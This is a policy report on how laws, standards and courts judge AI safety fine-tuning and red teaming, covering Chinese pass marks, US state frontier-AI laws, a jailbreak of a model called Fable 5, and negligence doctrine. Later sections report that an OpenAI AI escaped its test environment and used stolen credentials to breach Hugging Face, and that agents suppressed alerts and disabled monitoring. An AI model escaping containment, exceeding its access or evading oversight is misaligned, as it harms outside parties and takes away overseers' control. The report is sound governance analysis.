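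The duty also leaves out many outputs that safety fine-tuning addresses. Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including harm to mental health and harm from hateful content, but they decide through their own analysis whether these risks are systemic. A chatbot that sometimes gives cruel advice to a user in distress might therefore fall outside the most demanding requirements.

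US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. It required companies building the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government, along with any measures they had taken to improve those results.

That definition sets no minimum for effort, independence or success. An afternoon of structured testing could satisfy it, and a company could report poor results and still release the model. Even so, the required reports would have shown the government which companies had done little testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so neither the definition nor the reporting duty is in force. Laws in California and New York still use the order's threshold for the most powerful models, which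 is more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write guidelines on red teaming. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024, suggests red teaming as one of many ways to manage risk. It warns that the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise, and advises organisations to analyse findings further before basing decisions on them.

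NIST's guidance is voluntary, and NIST can revise it without waiting for a legislature. The guidance can still gain some legal force indirectly. The California and New York laws require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer that says it follows NIST's advice on red teaming but doesn't may have made a misleading statement.

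### A required result: China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in specifying the results a service must achieve. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and still relies on testing services with banks of questions. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but it has more force in practice than that label suggests because companies must pass a security assessment before they can register many public services.

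TC260-003 lists 31 risks, ranging from political content and discrimination to commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. The provider builds its own question banks to cover these risks and samples questions at random for each test.

| Question bank | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content, covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
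| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The test in the third row is a good feature that most Western laws lack. Without it, a provider could pass by refusing every question. Many questions the service should answer concern the same subjects as those it should refuse, such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a crude keyword filter would be unlikely to pass both tests.

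The pass marks measure conformity with the Chinese government's view of acceptable content, which excludes much that other countries would regard as legitimate political speech. A high score does not show that a model would refuse to help with a weapon. With a 90% pass mark, a service could also give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and pass, even if most of them concerned one serious risk.

Because the provider writes the questions, it can make them easy or train the model on them. If the model has memorised the question bank, even a random sample measures memory. With a small sample, a model below the 95% pass mark can also pass by luck. Suppose a model refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse in a large bank. It would have about a 10% chance of passing on a random sample of 300. If the provider drew five such samples and reported the best, the chance would be about 40%.

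A rule that requires a model's answers to pass a test does not depend on any one training method. A provider can use fine-tuning, a safety classifier or a method not yet invented. The test can become outdated, though. A bank of questions suits a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it reveals little about an agent that misuses a company's email account or a conversation that turns dangerous after 50 messages. Adding new questions every month would not fix this, because they would still test only one answer at a time.

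### Required disclosure: California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the first US state law aimed at developers of the most powerful models. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but SB 53 requires neither.

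The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and uses third parties to check whether those mitigations work. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report.

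None of these duties specifically requires safety fine-tuning or red teaming. Fine-tuning appears only in the rule for counting how much computing power went into a model. A developer that relies on either practice would describe it as a mitigation or as part of its risk assessment.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more demanding. The AGORA AI law database's entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reports that the version enacted in December 2025 prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* adds that developers would have had to publish their test procedures in enough detail for others to replicate them. Publishing these procedures would have helped outsiders check the figures in system cards.

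Neither rule is in the final law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026 that follows California's law much more closely. The new text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
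| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years, or sooner after certain changes |

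New York and California require frameworks that cover the same subjects, but New York's wording gives a regulator a somewhat better argument against a vague framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks identical despite this difference.

New York began implementing its RAISE Act in November 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). They have to identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates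 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Under the statute, registration does not cover how a developer trained or tested its model.

The office can also write rules and ask for more information. Hochul has suggested that the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The New York State Senate's text clearly lets the office demand extra reports and publications, but whether the office can impose a technical safeguard is less certain.

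Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. The California, New York and Illinois laws all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. These laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a light national standard, and describes the California and New York laws as likely targets.

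These laws turn a developer's own promises into legal duties. If a developer's framework says that outside experts will attack every new model for four weeks and the developer gives them only two, it has broken its framework and faces a penalty. A framework that promises only "appropriate testing" is much harder to break, so the penalty gives a cautious legal department a reason to remove the specific commitments that would be most useful to outsiders. Removing them is more awkward for a company that has already made detailed promises, because it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

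The transparency reports can also be accurate but uninformative. A developer must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, even if they were not involved at all. Neither statute specifies a test, a grader or a number of attempts. A developer could report only the change from the previous model, without the starting score, as Google does for its main text-safety test. It may also redact details to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain what kind of information it removed.

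The critical safety incidents that must be reported mostly involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak found by a tester is therefore not reportable unless someone has used it to cause one of those harms. Regulators might learn about the weakness only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

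The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes hate speech, leaks of one person's details and bad advice about self-harm, although much safety fine-tuning deals with these harms.

Disclosure laws are the least likely to go out of date when training methods change, because a developer can describe the new method. Their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more likely to go out of date. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the laws' duties won't apply to those models. The California Legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

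### Three draft clauses and two developers

In an invented example, a careful developer has trained its model over several rounds on varied examples and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It keeps whole groups of attacks out of training for testing, and new attacks succeed 3% of the time. A careless developer has fine-tuned its model once on a few hundred refusals, and new attacks succeed 40% of the time. A legislator is considering three clauses.

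| Draft clause | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must fine-tune its model for safety and red-team it | Passes | Passes |
| No more than 2% of attacks in a published test of 1,000 prompts may succeed | Fails, with 30 successes | Passes, with 5 successes |
| The developer must publish its methods, and independent experts who adapt their attacks must need at least five hours to find a universal jailbreak | Passes | Fails within an hour |

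Under the first clause, a careless developer that has fine-tuned its model could comply by hiring ten people to red-team it for an afternoon, filing their conversations and changing nothing. The legislator could add a minimum number of testers, hours or examples, but the developer could meet those numbers with simple attacks and near-identical examples of refusals. The clause would also still require a developer to carry out and pay for fine-tuning even if it found that reinforcement learning against an automated attacker worked better.

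The second clause wrongly ranks the careless developer above the careful one. The careless developer trained on the published prompts, so its model recognises them, while the careful developer left them out of its training data, so its score of 3% is a fair estimate of how often new attacks succeed. To pass, the careful developer can either train on those prompts too or make its model refuse more requests of every kind. Neither helps users much, and once every developer has done the same, the published score no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

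Keeping the prompts secret would stop developers from memorising them, but the regulator would then have to write new prompts regularly and choose a grader. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the choice of grader alone would have determined whether one model met a 2% limit. A secret list would also still be fixed, so it would not test the model against an attacker who adapts to it.

The third clause distinguishes between the two developers because the experts can try something else when an attack fails, so memorised prompts don't help the careless developer. Published methods show the experts which languages, tools or conversation lengths the developer left out, which gives them a place to start. The clause also lets developers choose how to make the model safer, so they can replace fine-tuning with a better technique without a change in the law.

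The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a clause that allowed none would have blocked them all. Requiring that experts need at least five hours to find one is a compromise, but the threshold is somewhat arbitrary because the time depends on the expert as well as the model. A regulator would need several teams, a fixed budget for each and a rule about the tools they may use. It would also have to raise the requirement as automated attacks improve.

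A careless developer could satisfy even this clause by making its model refuse nearly every request. To prevent this, the legislator would have to add a limit on false refusals, as China's standard does. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, they will be tempted to hire lenient ones, so the regulator should approve or assign the evaluators. Some of the published detail could also help attackers, so developers could give the full methods to the regulator and the evaluators and publish a less specific version.

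Experts have broadly supported the part of the clause about independence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk, depending on the type of risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey measured opinions, not results, and technically feasible audits may still be expensive. Of the texts now in force, the EU Code comes closest to the clause because it normally requires outside evaluation and tests of safeguards under attack, but it lets the signatory decide whether the results are good enough.

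### Whether a law should name the practices

The main argument for naming safety fine-tuning and red teaming in laws and standards is that it makes the requirements clearer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code will probably move companies towards safer practices because it turns the AI Act's broad duties into concrete standards. "Appropriate mitigations" may be clear enough to a company with a large safety team, but a firm of 20 people would learn more from an instruction to train on varied harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, attack the result, and test again after each change. An inspector can also quickly check whether the firm did any of this.

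Naming a practice in a law or standard can also set a minimum requirement. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, a thousand safety examples or fewer substantially reduced harmful answers, which even a small company could afford. Requiring every developer to do this much would stop few determined attackers, but it would prevent some of the easiest misuse.

Existing laws do not set that minimum where it would help most. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Code lets smaller companies report in less detail. Yet a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data can weaken the model's refusals without noticing. A short rule requiring such companies to run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning would address this known problem. The rule would also stay useful longer because it would not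 specify how to repair the model.

The case against requiring a named practice is strongest for the largest developers. They already fine-tune and red-team their models, so the requirement adds little except paperwork that they can present as proof of safety. The regulator would then also be open to Feffer and colleagues' charge of security theatre. Developers may also put money and staff into the named practice even when a safety classifier, better pre-training data or tighter access would prevent more harm.

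Another objection to prescriptive rules is that the technology changes faster than they can, which is why AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, warns that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a partial answer because the law produces evidence for later rules, but only if public bodies can verify what companies disclose.

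The main weakness of current disclosure laws is that a regulator that receives summaries cannot tell a careful developer from one that only describes its work well. Officials could reasonably name the practices in guidance, which they can revise quickly, while the law sets a minimum duty for companies that would otherwise do nothing. For the largest developers, the law could leave the method open but require the model to withstand attacks by independent testers while still answering harmless requests.

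## How regulators and courts judge whether a developer did enough

When a law calls for "appropriate" safeguards, someone must decide after a failure whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The US government had to decide this about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

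Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June.

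The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, says this included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the White House was reportedly concerned about China's access. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the US use of export controls on AI models.

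White House adviser David Sacks said that, before the order, the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases (summarized by ypyl, 2026, in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*). That warning is plausible, since the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, a more serious kind, in every system it tested.

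Some cybersecurity experts also urged the US to lift the ban, according to a 15 June report linked in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). People who defend computer systems use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so a ban takes a tool away from them too.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little that was not already available. Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the test.

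On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

### What the new classifier fixed

Fable 5 came back with an improved safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, notifies the user, and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

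A classifier was the obvious quick remedy because Anthropic could replace it without retraining Fable 5 and repeating the regression tests. The original defence included training Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, but the fix that came with the model's return was outside the model.

The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. It is weak evidence about techniques that nobody has reported yet, as is a retest of a fine-tuned model on the prompts that produced harmful outputs last time. Anthropic itself expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

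The government's own testing was broader. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to the Miami Herald. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic said CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

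That verdict is awkward for the government because the old safeguards were in place when it imposed the ban. Officials may have acted on a single report before their testers had assessed the whole system, or they may have wanted a higher standard for such a capable model. Either way, a developer could not tell from these events how strong its safeguards need to be.

Judging a developer is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as a failure. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says that Amazon's technique got through the margin and obtained only routine defensive work. Suppose one developer allows its model to look for bugs in a user's code and another blocks this as a precaution. If a tester gets the same bug report from both models, only the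 second model has been jailbroken. A regulator that treated every bypass as a failure would therefore penalise the more cautious company.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using powerful models to secure software. The version it outlined in June has four criteria.

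| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of attack tasks | It works for many different attack tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

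Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. The public account gives too little detail to score it on the other two criteria. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find would score high for breadth but low for discoverability. If someone then posted it online, its discoverability score would rise even though the model had not changed, so developers would need to reassess known jailbreaks as well as new ones.

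Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic describes the draft as unfinished, and it does not explain how to combine the four scores or what total should lead a government to act.

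The capability criterion also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors. If another developer releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the first model scores lower, because attackers now have an alternative. This is reasonable for measuring the additional harm a jailbreak causes. But if every developer relaxed its safeguards, every jailbreak would score lower, and the scale would not reflect the industry's carelessness.

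### Industry practice as evidence of reasonable care

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in negligence cases. In a typical case, someone has already suffered harm, and the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care and whether a lack of care caused the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding AI developers liable, because it is flexible enough to cover models with many different uses.

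No single federal standard defines reasonable care for AI. A court would probably have to draw on industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. If a developer did not test long conversations before release and all the other leading developers did, an injured user's lawyer would cite the omission as evidence of negligence.

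A defendant can also argue that it was careful because it did what everyone else did. Hand (1932) explains in *The T.J. Hooper* why this is not enough. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither crew heard them because neither tug had a working radio receiver. Four other tows took shelter after the morning forecast, before the evening forecast predicted stronger winds.

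Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugs responsible for lacking radio receivers, even though only one company on the coast supplied them as a general practice. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection to a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast of bad weather, which connected the missing radio to the loss.

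Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so the tug owners had no firm custom to rely on. Hand's statement about whole industries went further than the case required, but later courts have followed it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough on its own to establish liability. In a case over a fatal crash, for example, a court let Tesla cite an engineering standard that classed its driver-assistance system as one that a driver must supervise, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

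Industry custom should carry even less weight for AI. Hurwitz and Lu argue that courts value custom because it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and AI developers have had little time to learn. Anthropic's chat-based safety data, for instance, left its models poorly prepared to work as agents. If every developer had used the same kind of data, the practice would have been customary but not necessarily safe.

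The tug owners' case also involved a statute that required a radio transmitter. Hand considered it irrelevant, because a transmitter is for calling for help and the tugs had needed to hear a forecast. A court could respond the same way to a developer that relied on its compliance with state frontier AI laws. Those laws mainly require disclosure, so compliance would not establish that the developer had trained or tested its model properly.

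In a later case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P can stand for the reduction in probability. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model for its customer service chatbot and does not repeat the safety tests. If the tests would have cost $5,000 and cut the chance of a $2 million loss from 1% to 0.5%, they would have saved an average of $10,000. Skipping them would be careless, even if most small companies do the same.

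The injured person would still have to prove that the missing tests caused the harm, by showing that the tests would have revealed the weakened refusals, that a careful company would then have repaired the model, and that the repaired model would have refused the request in question. The last step could be difficult to prove, because a repaired model may still answer some harmful requests. No witness can say with certainty what the model would have done, but experts could run the repaired version many times and estimate how often it refuses.

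Ramakrishnan warns that liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A red team's report may later be used to prove that a company knew about a weakness, and a company can avoid creating this evidence by not looking. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something closely resembling a serious human wrong, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the case should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would make ignorance less useful as a defence. But Ramakrishnan also thinks that liability after the event is not enough by itself, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

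### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers dangers to the public at large. It does not allege negligence. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

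OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in itself. It said in July that its AI had escaped an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. California's further claims are allegations on which no court has ruled. They include that:

- the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight
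- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped
- it broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards
- it told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves safeguards out of models while it experiments with them. This is ordinary practice by itself, since testers need such versions to find out what a model can do. The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI did not contain or monitor those models properly. If that is true, safety fine-tuning of the public version would be no defence, because the harm occurred before release.

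OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. In a negligence case, the comparison with other labs would be relevant evidence but would not be decisive under *The T.J. Hooper*. The comparison matters less to the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said and did. Industry practice may matter more to the nuisance claim if the court considers whether OpenAI's conduct was reasonable.

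Boone reports that Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its October statement that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI therefore faces criticism for what it published and for what it allegedly withheld, the problem Ramakrishnan describes. A court could reduce the incentive to stay silent by treating prompt disclosure and repair as evidence of care.

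Other suits concern the kinds of output that safety fine-tuning is meant to prevent. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, includes claims of negligence and of strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness (PPC Land (2026)). The state also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. A court hearing the negligence claim could have to decide how much fine-tuning and testing a careful developer would have done.

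### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026) first reported them in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises the details, which come from an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

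These demands are used to gather evidence before any possible lawsuit and are not findings that either company broke the law. The request for marketing materials alongside safety records suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they did.

A company can mislead people by describing an accurate test result too broadly. Anthropic wrote that its new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. If it advertised that the classifier blocks 99% of jailbreaks, it would be using the same figure to make a claim that the test could not support. Marketing staff therefore need to see the limits of a red-team result as well as the percentage.

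### Who does the checking

Regulators and courts rarely test models themselves. They depend on people whose access and independence vary.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own red team | Early access to every version of the model | The developer can overrule it or keep its findings private |
| Government institute | Does not depend on the developer for its income | Often needs the developer's cooperation, and may face political pressure |
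| Paid outside evaluator | Specialist knowledge and agreed access | The developer may choose it, pay it and limit what it sees |
| Business partner | Experience of using the model in practice | Its own commercial interests |
| Unpaid researcher | Free to choose what to test and publish | Usually sees only the public version, and takes a legal risk |

An evaluator's formal independence is a poor guide on its own to whether it will find and report problems, and its access to the model can matter just as much. Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the suspension even though it had invested in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because it could test the model with the classifiers off.

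Government testers can come to depend on the company they are assessing. After the suspension, Anthropic offered selected US agencies earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to work beside them. This should let the agencies test more thoroughly, but it also makes them more reliant on Anthropic. In the Fable 5 case, the Department of Commerce imposed the controls, tested the safeguards and approved the model's return. The public would have had more reason to trust the decision if a separate body had reviewed it.

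Demand for evaluators is growing. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the work and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

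That report illustrates how small the field is. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's emergency services office, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. This does not mean that their advice was biased. A strict ban on evaluators with ties to developers could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, so regulators may have to settle for requiring evaluators to disclose those ties and to wait before assessing a former employer.

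### Legal protection for outside testers

A researcher who has no contract with a developer may break its terms of service by attempting a jailbreak, and could lose access or face a lawsuit. Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive reports of security flaws. A reporting channel helps most when it comes with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow certain rules. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice make a similar promise.

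A developer's promise covers only the developer's own legal rights. If an AI agent enters somebody else's computer system during a researcher's test, its owner can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. Governments can also stop outside testing altogether, even by accident. While the export controls kept Fable 5 offline, researchers outside Anthropic could not look for other weaknesses in it.

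Images of child sexual abuse are the hardest case. In the UK and many other countries, making or possessing such images is a crime, and this can include AI-generated images. A tester who checks whether an image generator refuses to make them therefore risks committing a crime if the safeguard fails. Developers have had to rely on indirect checks, such as searching the training data for abusive material, which cannot fully show what the finished model will produce. A company's safe harbour cannot remove the tester's legal risk, because a company has no power to permit a crime.

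In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test under strict conditions whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. Testers could then find a failure before release, instead of waiting for images to appear online. Limiting permission to approved organisations makes sense for such material, since a general research exemption would give offenders an excuse. But independent researchers without authorisation would still risk prosecution, so the quality of the testing would depend on whom ministers approve and how much access developers give them.
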